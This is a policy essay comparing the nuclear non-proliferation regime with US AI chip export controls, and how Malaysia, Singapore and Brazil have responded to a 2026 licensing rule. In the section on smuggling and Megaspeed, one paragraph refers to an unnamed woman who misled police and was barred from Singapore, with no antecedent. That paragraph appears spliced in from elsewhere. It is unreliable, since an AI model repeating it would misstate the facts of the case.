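The Carnegie Endowment explains that a government could do without its own bomb if it was certain that its superpower ally would protect it. Early in 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a secret list of eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. Asterisk names them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built the bomb, and none of them had a nuclear protector it could rely on. Of the four that didn't, Australia, Japan and West Germany had defence treaties with the United States, and Sweden was neutral.

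One person's list of eight countries is a small sample, but Scandinavia shows the same pattern. Norway ruled out nuclear weapons once it was in NATO, according to Verdier, while Sweden, outside the alliance, continued its programme for years. He also argues that North Korea, Iraq and Iran sped up their programmes when Soviet guarantees lost credibility and then lapsed around 1990. This is plausible for North Korea, which had a defence treaty with Moscow, but it is a poor explanation for Iran, which had no Soviet protection.

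It is hard to tell what reassured the allies. In Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews of recent nuclear history, the historian Hal Brands asks how much countries like West Germany and South Korea relied on the American guarantee itself. They may have relied more on the American soldiers stationed there, who made the guarantee believable.

States without a superpower ally had only the Security Council's assurances. Resolution 255 of 1968 merely welcomed some nuclear powers' intention to help the victim of a nuclear attack. Resolution 984 of April 1995 took note of statements in which all five nuclear-weapon states promised not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states. All but China made an exception for a state that attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power. The resolution also mentioned medical and humanitarian help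 for a victim of nuclear attack, and compensation from the aggressor.

The UN Security Council passed Resolution 984 a month before the NPT's members agreed to make the treaty permanent, so the nuclear powers evidently thought it would help win votes. The resolution offered weak protection, because all five nuclear powers can veto Council action, including action against themselves. Ukraine had received separate assurances in 1994, when it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Russia signed those assurances and later invaded Ukraine.

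American protection should make governments that depend on it reluctant to defy chip controls. This matters most in Taiwan, which makes the chips and has no other protector. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe also have a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington, but they can buy chips without a licence, so the controls require little of them. Of the five countries BIS added in November 2026, Thailand and Brazil have defence treaties with the United States from the early Cold War, but neither relies on American protection the way Japan does. Malaysia and Indonesia have no such treaty.

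A security guarantee could also replace the bomb because it met the same need for security, but it can't replace chips. An American promise to defend Malaysia doesn't help a Malaysian bank train its own fraud model.

### Pressure from both superpowers

The guarantees also gave Washington something it could threaten to withdraw. The United States threatened in the mid-1970s to stop deliveries of fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction in South Korea unless the country gave up the French reprocessing plant. It also promised to keep its troops there. Verdier reports a similar episode in Taiwan at about the same time.

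The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman put such pressure at the centre of their explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Some scholars had described the NPT as a grand bargain that states accepted willingly, and others as a cartel that kept newcomers out. Coe and Vaynman argue that it needed both consent and coercion. Some states would go without the bomb only if coerced, but the superpowers could not coerce everyone. They could enforce the treaty against a few states because most had joined voluntarily.

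Neither superpower would have wanted to restrain its allies alone. If Washington had stopped West Germany and Taiwan from building bombs while Moscow let its own allies build them, the United States would have borne the burden of the policy and the Soviet Union would have gained from it. Each had also lost influence over an ally that built its own bomb. France tested one in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later, and China broke with the Soviet Union and built a bomb against Moscow's wishes. Coe and Vaynman support their case with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

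In his contribution to Maddux, the Italian historian Leopoldo Nuti says Coe and Vaynman make too much of France and China as a motive. He thinks the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other and because Moscow feared a West German bomb. He adds that both superpowers put wider strategic aims ahead of non-proliferation when the two conflicted. For example, Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, explaining that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

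In a related argument, Nicholas Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that from the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible, it deterred states from starting weapons programmes. Sanctions have rarely stopped a programme that was already under way. Governments that depended on the United States for trade or security could foresee what they would lose by seeking a bomb. Only insulated, inward-looking regimes went ahead, and sanctions usually failed against them because they had the least to lose. Miller tests this with data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

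In an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on Miller's work, Coe objects that Miller neglects the Soviet Union's part. Timing also limits the argument. The NPT already had 91 members by 1975, according to Asterisk, so a threat that became credible only later in the decade can't be the reason they joined. It may well be a reason they kept to the treaty afterwards.

Of these arguments, Miller's applies best to chips. Malaysian and Singaporean technology companies depend heavily on American suppliers, so most are likely to comply, and open defiance is likely to come mainly from countries such as Russia and Iran that have already lost those suppliers. Reports of smuggling would also make the controls look weaker than they are, because nobody reports compliance, such as a Johor company's decision not to build a data centre for a Chinese customer.

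Pressure will probably achieve less this time, for two reasons. Nuclear weapons programmes were rare, expensive and run by governments, whereas any trader can resell servers. More importantly, the other great power, China, is now the main target of the controls. The United States and the Soviet Union together had a virtual monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, according to Verdier, so a government that Washington cut off could not expect Moscow to supply it instead. China has good reason to sell chips to a government that falls out with the United States, and is held back mainly by how few good chips it can make.

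Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until those powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

A threat also needs a believable promise to leave alone those who comply. In a report on nuclear sanctions, CNAS (2019), another Washington think tank, argues that American conduct towards Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya has made that promise hard to believe. BIS's threats to individual companies meet this condition fairly well, because a company that checks its customers and keeps within the published threshold can expect to avoid punishment. Its treatment of countries does not meet the condition, because a government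 that can't tell what would get it off the list of licensed states has less reason to try.

Pressure may be working less well even in the nuclear field. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute brief *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) attributes the weakening of the nuclear regime to growing competition among the great powers.

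### States with nothing to renounce

The NPT has around 190 parties, but only about thirty countries have ever explored building nuclear weapons. Well over a hundred governments therefore gave up something they had never looked into when they joined. Verdier names Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco among the countries that ratified quickly. They were at peace with their neighbours, and signing gave them access to American fuel for the small research reactors they had or were planning.

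Verdier's model explains why the superpowers combined a treaty for everyone with private deals for some. In the Argentine and Brazilian example, each country needed an inducement worth 6 points, the 10 points of influence minus the 4 points that a bomb would cost. A country with a rivalry worth 5 points would need only 1, and one with a rivalry worth 40 would need 36. A treaty that offered every country 36 would give nearly all of them more than they needed. The superpowers gave up less by offering everyone a little, adding an alliance or a threat for countries like South Korea, and leaving out and penalising countries like India that would have needed too large an inducement.

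Chip controls sort countries into groups that look similar to those in Verdier's model. Most countries can buy freely, the UAE has its own deal, and China faces restrictions. But BIS sorts countries mainly by the risk that chips will reach China, while Verdier's model sorts them by how much they give up by accepting restraint. Malaysia became a licensed state because of its data-centre industry, which is also why it has so much to lose.

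What states give up by forgoing chips can also grow over time, which was rarely true of nuclear weapons. Senegal had no use for a bomb in 1970 and has none now. It may have little use for a thousand H100s this year, but it could want them by 2030 if its economy and electricity supply grow. Many governments now tolerate chip controls because the controls barely affect them, and some will mind more as they find uses for AI. Governments that can't buy chips because they lack money or electricity aren't choosing restraint.

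### The promises in the treaty

If states had joined mainly for the promises, many should have been disappointed by 1980, because arsenals had grown and suppliers had become stricter. They also gained nothing from Article V, the treaty's most specific offer, which promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without the research costs. Verdier treats this as the main reward for joining, but nobody found a use for such explosions that justified them, and no non-nuclear-weapon state ever received one. Yet states kept joining, and none announced that it was leaving until North Korea did.

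The lack of departures is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government that left would come under suspicion and might lose its supply of reactor fuel. A government that stays under those conditions is acquiescing. Governments could also show disappointment without leaving, as Brazil did when it refused stricter terms.

The promises seem to have affected how willingly states joined more than whether they refrained from building nuclear weapons. They let a minister in Lagos or Mexico City defend the treaty to parliament as a balanced agreement, even if his country had no intention of building a bomb. That willingness mattered because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, pressuring reluctant states was feasible only while most others joined willingly. If the same explanation holds for chips, companies will mostly obey the controls without any promises, but their governments will do little to help,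 for example when BIS asks customs officers in Port Klang, Malaysia's main port, to open a container.

### How much did the treaty itself do?

The number of members doesn't show how much the treaty achieved, because states chose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of member. The first never wanted the bomb and would have behaved the same without a treaty. The second was planning to build one but joined reluctantly under pressure, and inspections and the risk of punishment then stopped it from going ahead. In the third, a government with no nuclear ambitions ratified the treaty, and a later government regretted this but could not leave without revealing that it wanted a bomb. The treaty restrained only the last two kinds. Outsiders can't reliably tell the three apart, because a government that wants a bomb has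 good reason to act like one that doesn't.

A fair test of the treaty's effect would assign countries to it at random, which is impossible, so it is unsurprising that earlier studies disagreed. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that treaty members were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu came closest to solving the problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's measurable characteristics in each year to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched years in which a country was a member with years in which a very similar country was not, and compared how the two groups behaved. According to CSIS, they estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while a member had a 1.14 percent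 chance, which is more than 80 percent lower.

Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure. Suppose two countries in 1972 had similar economies, rivals and alliances, but one cabinet had privately decided against a bomb. That country would have been more likely to sign, and researchers comparing the two would credit the treaty with a decision the cabinet had already made. Fuhrmann and Lupu accept that they can't rule this out, but they calculated that such a hidden influence would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The CSIS commentary calls their answer the most credible one so far, but warns that statistics may never settle the question.

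The method could also understate the treaty's effect. If West Germany's membership reassured a country that had not joined, that country would have been more restrained too, narrowing the gap between members and non-members.

On balance, the estimate is good evidence that the treaty had an effect, though perhaps one smaller than 80 percent. It is much less useful for explaining how the treaty worked. A state that joined the NPT got inspections of its neighbours, inspections of its own plants, a greater risk of punishment if it cheated, and a claim to civilian help. Fuhrmann and Lupu measured the combined effect of all these, so their estimate is consistent with explanations based on either pressure or the bargain.

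### Which reasons carry over to chips?

Much evidence supports the view that the NPT's promises were never the main reason for its success. The countries that came closest to building a bomb and then stopped, such as South Korea and Taiwan, stopped under American pressure and with American protection. Most of the others had no weapons programme to give up. Someone who accepts this account can reasonably doubt that a chip version of Article VI would change Malaysia's behaviour.

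But the same account gives the controls only limited support. On this account, Senegal and Bolivia joined the treaty because it required them to give up little, whereas Malaysia and Brazil have companies that want the chips now. The United States can press countries to accept the controls, as it did with the treaty, but without the Soviet Union pressing them too. If both explanations are right, third countries should comply while American chips are clearly the best they can get, and comply less once China can sell them chips that are nearly as good.

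If states joined the treaty mainly for assurance that their neighbours would not get nuclear weapons, the outlook for the chip controls is worse. Sweden gave up a weapon it could have built and got a neighbour without one, whereas Malaysia gives up some of its access to chips and gets nothing it wanted from Indonesia. The United States would have to persuade third countries that the danger behind the controls threatens them too, and BIS has described it mainly as a threat from China to the United States. Governments in Tokyo and Taipei probably need little persuading, but Brazil, which sells more to China than to any other country, would need a lot.

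The five explanations also reinforced one another in the nuclear case, which may be the hardest thing to reproduce with chip controls. Every country that willingly joined the NPT reassured its neighbours and left Washington and Moscow with one fewer country to coerce. When BIS adds a country to the list of destinations that require a licence, it has another place to supervise and needs help from local officials whose government never agreed to the rules.

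## How have third countries responded to chip controls so far?

On 18 November 2026, two days after BIS released its rule on remote access, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told reporters in Shenzhen that data-centre operators who wanted American chips "have to comply with the US rules and regulations". He promised to inform all 117 of the country's approved data-centre projects of the requirements once Washington had officially explained them. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, he also wanted the United States to vet the buyers and tell Malaysia which companies planned to bring chips in.

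Johari was describing the conditions for buying the chips, and he may not have thought them fair. Other governments have complained, bargained or quietly helped American officials, and several have done more than one of these at once. Meanwhile, companies on their territory have allegedly evaded the controls.

### The complaints of 2025

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put ten of the European Union's 27 members in its top tier and the other 17 in the middle tier, although goods move freely among all of them. The day it appeared, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič issued a statement of concern, arguing that the United States had an economic and security interest in letting the whole Union buy chips without limits. Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said his government would try to get the decision changed, and Switzerland raised the matter with the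 US government.

These governments objected mainly to their own ranking. The European Commission argued that the EU was a trustworthy customer, and so more or less conceded that the United States may rank its customers by trust.

India negotiated with the United States, and when Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Washington in February 2025, the two governments promised a joint plan for building American-supplied AI infrastructure in India. In March, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

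The complaints may have had some effect. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it said the tiers would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". But it also said the rule would have stifled American innovation, and Nvidia had campaigned hard against it, so the foreign objections may have had little influence.

The November 2026 rule left objectors with fewer potential allies. It named five countries, whereas the Diffusion Rule had put more than a hundred in its middle tier. Poland, Switzerland and India can still buy chips without a licence, so they have much less reason to support Malaysia.

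### Malaysia tightens its own rules

Malaysia began requiring permits to export high-performance American AI chips in July 2025, more than a year before BIS listed it. Exporters must give 30 days' notice and tell the ministry if they have reasonable grounds to suspect misuse, according to Today Headline's *Malaysia controls AI chip exports as U.S. targets China smuggling*. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the permit requirement followed pressure from Washington. The requirement covers only chips that leave the country, and Malaysia still requires no licence to import them.

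The government moved much faster in November 2026, when the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed made headlines over suspicions that it had helped Chinese customers get Nvidia chips. On 10 November Johari said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had asked for an investigation. Three days later his ministry said that its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant had not cleared the company. The ministry was also checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

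On 12 November, Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used for most AI work) they import. The rule will cover only GPUs subject to American export controls, as he later explained in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Digital Ministry is drafting a wider bill on data centres, which it expects to reach parliament in 2027.

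Johari's ministry admitted that it did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. Nobody had required operators to report them, and most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, pointed out that a colocation company, which provides the building and power for other firms' servers, may itself have little idea who ends up using the computing.

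Those customers matter a great deal to the industry. People in it estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The American threshold is tiny by comparison. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the rate at xAI's Colossus, the 758 H100s that cross the threshold would draw little more than a megawatt:

758 × 1.5 kilowatts ≈ 1.1 megawatts

Half of Malaysia's data centre capacity is 700 megawatts. Much of that may run ordinary servers, which the rule doesn't cover, but a single data centre that gave Chinese companies access to 2 megawatts of H100s would need a licence.

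By 25 November Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, had told Bloomberg, "We will comply". The government had also pledged to tell operators not to host or serve firms that the United States had just blacklisted. Compliance might be costly, since data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. But CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculated that the American rule would take only 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027 in the bank's worst case. That case assumes six months of disruption and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction.

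The loss would fall much more heavily on particular companies. YTL Power, whose group hosts Nvidia-based data centres, lost an eighth of its market value in a few days as investors wondered how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. If the government had quarrelled with Washington to protect such companies, it would have put the whole industry at risk.

### Singapore helps without enforcing

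Singapore's government told parliament in February 2025 that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But it expected companies to take those controls into account and would not condone firms that used their links with Singapore to get round them, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong kept to that position after the November 2026 rule. "We do not enforce America's export controls," he said on 24 November, but added that Singapore did not want companies to abuse it as a conduit. The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that his government was working with Washington on a mechanism that would let the Americans enforce the controls themselves. It had already let BIS officials inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents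 in June 2025. Singapore's own police and customs look for breaches of Singaporean law, such as false declarations.

This is acquiescence in a fairly pure form. Singapore opens its door to the foreign inspector but has not adopted the foreign rule.

In return, Singapore wants what its ministers call "trusted access" to American technology. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* reports that Josephine Teo, the digital minister, spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November, and that the two governments agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for Singaporean users. The agreement does not exempt anyone from the licence requirement. At a conference in the United States the day before the call, Teo had mentioned that about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore, which gives her some leverage.

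Singapore thinks that help should go both ways. Wong said that his government had asked the United States for information about Megaspeed and that "not all of it was forthcoming". Teo said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that investigators had also received very little from Supermicro, the American server maker that they believe took part in the transactions. She acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons to withhold information. BIS will nevertheless judge Singaporean licence applications partly on how well Singapore cooperates with it, while Singapore has no equivalent way to penalise BIS for poor cooperation.

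### Brazil's muted reply

Brazil had less warning than Malaysia and reacted more calmly. In Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*, anonymous officials said that the government might negotiate or contest the rule, but that the subject had caused no great concern. They thought American control over the production and supply of advanced chips gave Washington a great deal of influence over who could buy them.

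Within days, the Brazilian government said in an official statement that the measure was "not a prohibition" but a requirement for authorisation, and that it was too early to judge the effect on imports. It also set up a task force under ministers Márcio Elias Rosa and Esther Dweck to measure the impact. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026) adds that the United States said it listed Brazil because the country's data centres were growing rapidly and because Huawei, the Chinese technology company, runs cloud services there. The United States did not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips.

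Brazilian industry was more openly critical. ABES, which represents about 2,000 software and technology companies, said the rule could create unequal competition between Brazilian firms and the local subsidiaries of American ones. It also worried about universities and research centres that need advanced computing. But it wanted Brazil to respond by negotiating with Washington, including on better cooperation over export controls.

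The Brazilian state plans to buy a supercomputer and may soon have to apply for a licence itself. Queiroz (2026) says in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the US rule could directly affect the purchase. Brazil has things to bargain with, and The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) mentions that it earlier offered minerals for chips.

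Opinion writers have stated the objection more strongly than ministers have. Juliana Antonelli, who directs the Brazilian institute Atlantos, accepts that no country has to hand strategic technology to its adversaries. But Antonelli (2026) argues in *Entre Washington e Pequim* that the rule turns a commercial relationship into a permanent process of political authorisation and makes Brazil's choices about its own infrastructure depend on a foreign power. Brazil's government could raise the same objection with BIS while the comment period is open.

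### Banks reacted first

Lenders reacted faster than most governments. Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company, was arranging a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia processors for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Veja's *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* cites a Bloomberg report that banks stopped work on the loan after the rule appeared, and that people at five institutions discussed dropping out.

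ByteDance is also the intended customer of a data centre at Pecém, in the Brazilian state of Ceará, with planned investment of more than 200 billion reais. The exemption for recommender systems may not protect TikTok, because it lifts only the limit on computing for Chinese companies, and shipping advanced chips to Brazil still requires a licence. On 3 December banks were reassessing a $1.2 billion loan for the project, though building work continued, according to InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda* (2026).

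A bank will hesitate over such a loan if it doubts that the borrower will get the chips, even if it has no view on China or sovereignty. Much of the compliance with chip controls probably comes from decisions like this, made without consulting the local government.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Chinese companies can get around the controls in two ways, which reports often conflate. One is smuggling restricted chips into China, which is illegal. The other is renting the same chips in Malaysia or Indonesia, which apparently broke no rule before November 2026. Sales figures can also suggest diversion where there was none.

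Nvidia's revenue figures make Singapore look like a suspiciously large buyer for a city of six million people. Nvidia counted sales by billing location, and many multinational companies handle their billing in Singapore. Customers there accounted for about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but according to figures for 2025 in The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won't allow circumvention*, only about 1 percent of the chips stayed there. Most of the rest went directly to customers in other countries. Some may have gone on to China, but the billing figures don't show how many.

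Chinese companies have rented chips remotely, and quite openly. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought servers with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use from a data centre in Jakarta. The purchase was several times the amount that now requires a licence.

There is also good evidence of smuggling, though much of it consists of charges that courts have yet to test. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. That November, American prosecutors accused four people of conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and alleged that about 400 older A100s arrived. Successful smugglers leave few records, so CNAS's 2025 estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China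 in 2024 is wide, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Megaspeed is the best-known case and the easiest to overstate. Singapore's police and customs began investigating the company in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. In October 2025, reports said American authorities were looking into whether it had helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips.

Singapore has established only that she knowingly gave the police inaccurate information. The authorities gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning, but they never investigated her for espionage. On 23 November the United States moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a risk that advanced computing technology would reach unauthorised users. BIS needs reasonable grounds for concern to list a company, a much lower standard than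 a criminal conviction requires. Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes American export law extremely seriously, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has announced a finding that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Johari said on 18 November that he had seen no documents showing that tenants of Malaysian data centres had traded or re-exported the chips. A few days earlier, he had said he could not see which law would let him investigate a company that bought GPUs and used them in its own Malaysian data centre. An activity that Washington regards as a serious leak may therefore be ordinary business where it takes place.

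These cases suggest weak supervision, but none shows a third country's government organising evasion. The governments had little reason to improve supervision while the data centres were bringing in money and the rules were another country's.

### The trouble with buying Chinese chips

A government that resented the controls could encourage its companies to buy from Huawei, and Malaysia came close to doing so in public. In May 2025 its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would run a national AI project on servers using Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 units planned by 2026. American officials noticed at once. A day later her office withdrew the remarks, and the trade ministry described the project as a private company's venture.

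The US government had warned a week earlier that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, on the grounds that Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A Malaysian buyer that tried to depend less on Nvidia therefore risked losing access to Nvidia's chips. Brazil faced a similar problem, since BIS cited Huawei's cloud business there as one of its reasons for requiring licences.

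G42, the Emirati AI company, began removing Huawei equipment in 2023 while seeking closer ties with American suppliers. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The UAE later received favourable terms on chips, so G42's choice looks sensible in hindsight.

The limited supply of Chinese chips has kept third countries from switching to them as much as American pressure has. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. If he was right, Huawei had few left to sell to countries such as Malaysia or Brazil. Kessler had an interest in making the controls look effective, but Chinese buyers alone would have taken that many chips.

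Replacing American software is easier than replacing American chips. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's open Qwen model, having earlier used Meta's. Anyone can download Qwen without an export licence, but running it still requires chips, and the best ones usually come from Nvidia.

### Counting votes and signatures

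Statements to reporters come from only a few ministers, who said what they thought wise to say publicly. The closest available measure of wider opinion is a vote in the UN General Assembly. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted a China-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. In it, the Assembly expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes and urged states not to keep restrictions that conflicted with their obligations.

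| Position on the resolution of December 2021 | States | Share of the UN's 193 members |
|---|---|---|
| For | 78 | 40 percent |
| Against | 53 | 27 percent |
| Abstained | 32 | 17 percent |
| Did not vote | 30 | 16 percent |

The United States and most of its allies voted no. China can fairly say that more governments shared its complaint about export restrictions than rejected it, but not that most of the world did, because 115 of the 193 members voted no, abstained or did not vote.

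The vote is also weak evidence of how governments view AI chip controls. It took place ten months before the first modern chip rules, and the resolution covered all peaceful technology, including nuclear and chemical goods. After the Assembly endorsed the NPT in 1968, governments had to decide whether to sign it. Voting for the 2021 resolution committed a government to nothing, so a state could support it and still help BIS trace a shipment. The Assembly adopted a second resolution on the subject in 2022.

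Countries stop disagreeing when a resolution's language is even vaguer. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted another Chinese-sponsored resolution, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, without a vote and with American support.

Leaders of 20 countries and the EU signed the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September 2026. They wanted limits on the most advanced AI systems, so they can't only have wanted to buy more chips. The declaration suggests that some third countries would accept AI controls they had helped to write. But a government can want rules for frontier models, wherever companies build them, and still object to American chip licences. The declaration also doesn't show how many signatories would accept limits that put them at a disadvantage.

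### Would they comply if they had a choice?

One government might agree with Washington that the Chinese army should not have the best AI chips. Another might think the November rule is an insult but have data centres that need Nvidia's chips. Both would tell operators to obey, promise to look for smugglers and ask for talks about easier licences, and their press statements might be almost identical.

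A few details suggest that dependence on American chips explains much of what third countries have done. Brazilian officials cited American control of supply when explaining Washington's influence. Malaysia's disclosure rule will count only GPUs that are under American export controls. If the government were worried about powerful AI computing in itself, or about what Chinese companies do with it, it would presumably want to know about Huawei's chips too. Ministers may simply have wanted to spare operators some paperwork, but the rule still follows the American control list rather than any Malaysian assessment of danger.

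If Chinese manufacturers could export large numbers of chips nearly as good as Nvidia's, it would be clearer which governments accept the reasons for the controls. An operator in Johor could then serve ByteDance on Chinese hardware. A government that accepted those reasons would discourage this even if its country lost business, while one that had complied only because it needed Nvidia's chips would welcome the investment, unless it still feared American penalties. Few governments have faced this choice in the four years since the first chip rule, because there have been so few Chinese chips to buy.

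## Could chip controls be given the terms they lack?

A government that complies with chip controls only because it needs Nvidia's chips has little reason to help enforce them once it finds another supplier. Several researchers have proposed bargains that would give such a government a better reason to help. These proposals borrow openly from the nuclear regime and differ mainly in how much the leading AI powers would have to offer or give up.

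### Five proposals

The plan closest to the NPT is the Secure Chips Agreement, described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Member states would regulate the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and a new International AI Agency would check that they did. Only member governments that met the standard could import the best chips in large numbers, but those that failed it or stayed out could qualify later. The agreement is modeled on the safeguards condition on exports in Article III of the NPT.

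The agreement could start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the main steps in making these chips. They would first keep a registry of advanced chips, using reports from as few as six companies. Audits and security features in the chips would follow. Suppliers would refuse chips to states outside the agency only in the last stage. Ordinary electronics would be exempt, and only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

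Malaysia would gain a published standard that it could meet through its own conduct, whereas BIS now also considers American foreign policy. Members would promise not to use their chips for excessively risky training, a promise that would also cover American companies. But those companies could own as many chips as they liked, and Belfield concedes that critics may call the agreement unfair for the same reasons as the NPT.

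*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) adds a duty to share the gains from AI. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the arrangement, and most states willing to follow its safety rules could join. Members that stood to gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for the others, especially poorer ones. Recipients would help design these programmes from the start. They might choose cheap access to AI models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. Ghana would have a firmer claim than it has under Article IV only if members agreed on amounts, which O'Keefe leaves open.

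Each government would enforce the common standards at home. Inspectors from a central body would check that enforcement, and members would also review one another, as governments already do with rules against money laundering. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier chips and software. Non-members would face controls on chips and perhaps also on cloud computing and model weights.

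*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager 2024) describes a looser arrangement called NPT+. A few great powers would keep the most advanced AI, agree on norms for using it and deny it to everyone else. They would compensate the excluded states, for example with online access to finished AI systems. Inspectors would mostly track goods that cross borders, and the great powers might reveal little more to one another than their military doctrines. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that a divide between haves and have-nots is probably unavoidable. But NPT+ leaves room for China among the haves, as the NPT did, while Belfield thinks his agency would more likely consist of American allies.

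None of these plans would stop the leading powers from building ever larger AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty that would. It would limit how much computation any member could use to train a model and restrict research into better algorithms. Members would locate their existing AI chips, gather them at known sites, track new ones as they were made and monitor what they were used for. In return, each member would get evidence that the others were obeying the same limits. Non-members would face sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs. The plan aims for worldwide participation and could hardly work without the United States and China.

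*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already proposed a shared limit, in a draft treaty that combined principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe how chip registries, production quotas and limits built into the hardware could enforce a pause.

Such a limit would give Brazil something stronger than Article VI, because American companies would have to stop at the same threshold as everyone else. It is also the term a great power is least likely to grant. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. In their view, the 1972 ban on biological weapons doesn't count, because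 the nuclear powers already had something better. British analysts had concluded that biological weapons would deter almost no one who wasn't already deterred by the hydrogen bomb. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences once the technology began to look useful.

The UN's proposals require no restraint from anyone. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund that would, among other things, help pay for shared computing in countries without enough of their own. With no commitments to join, there would be no outsiders to punish. The fund would therefore resemble the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which also helps states that never joined the NPT.

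A fund of that programme's size could buy only somewhat more than 4,300 H100s a year, or about 30 for each country the programme supports, with nothing left for electricity. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) suggests pooling computing power, as states pool money for particle physics at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. A research team in Ghana could then use thousands of chips for a week instead of owning 30.

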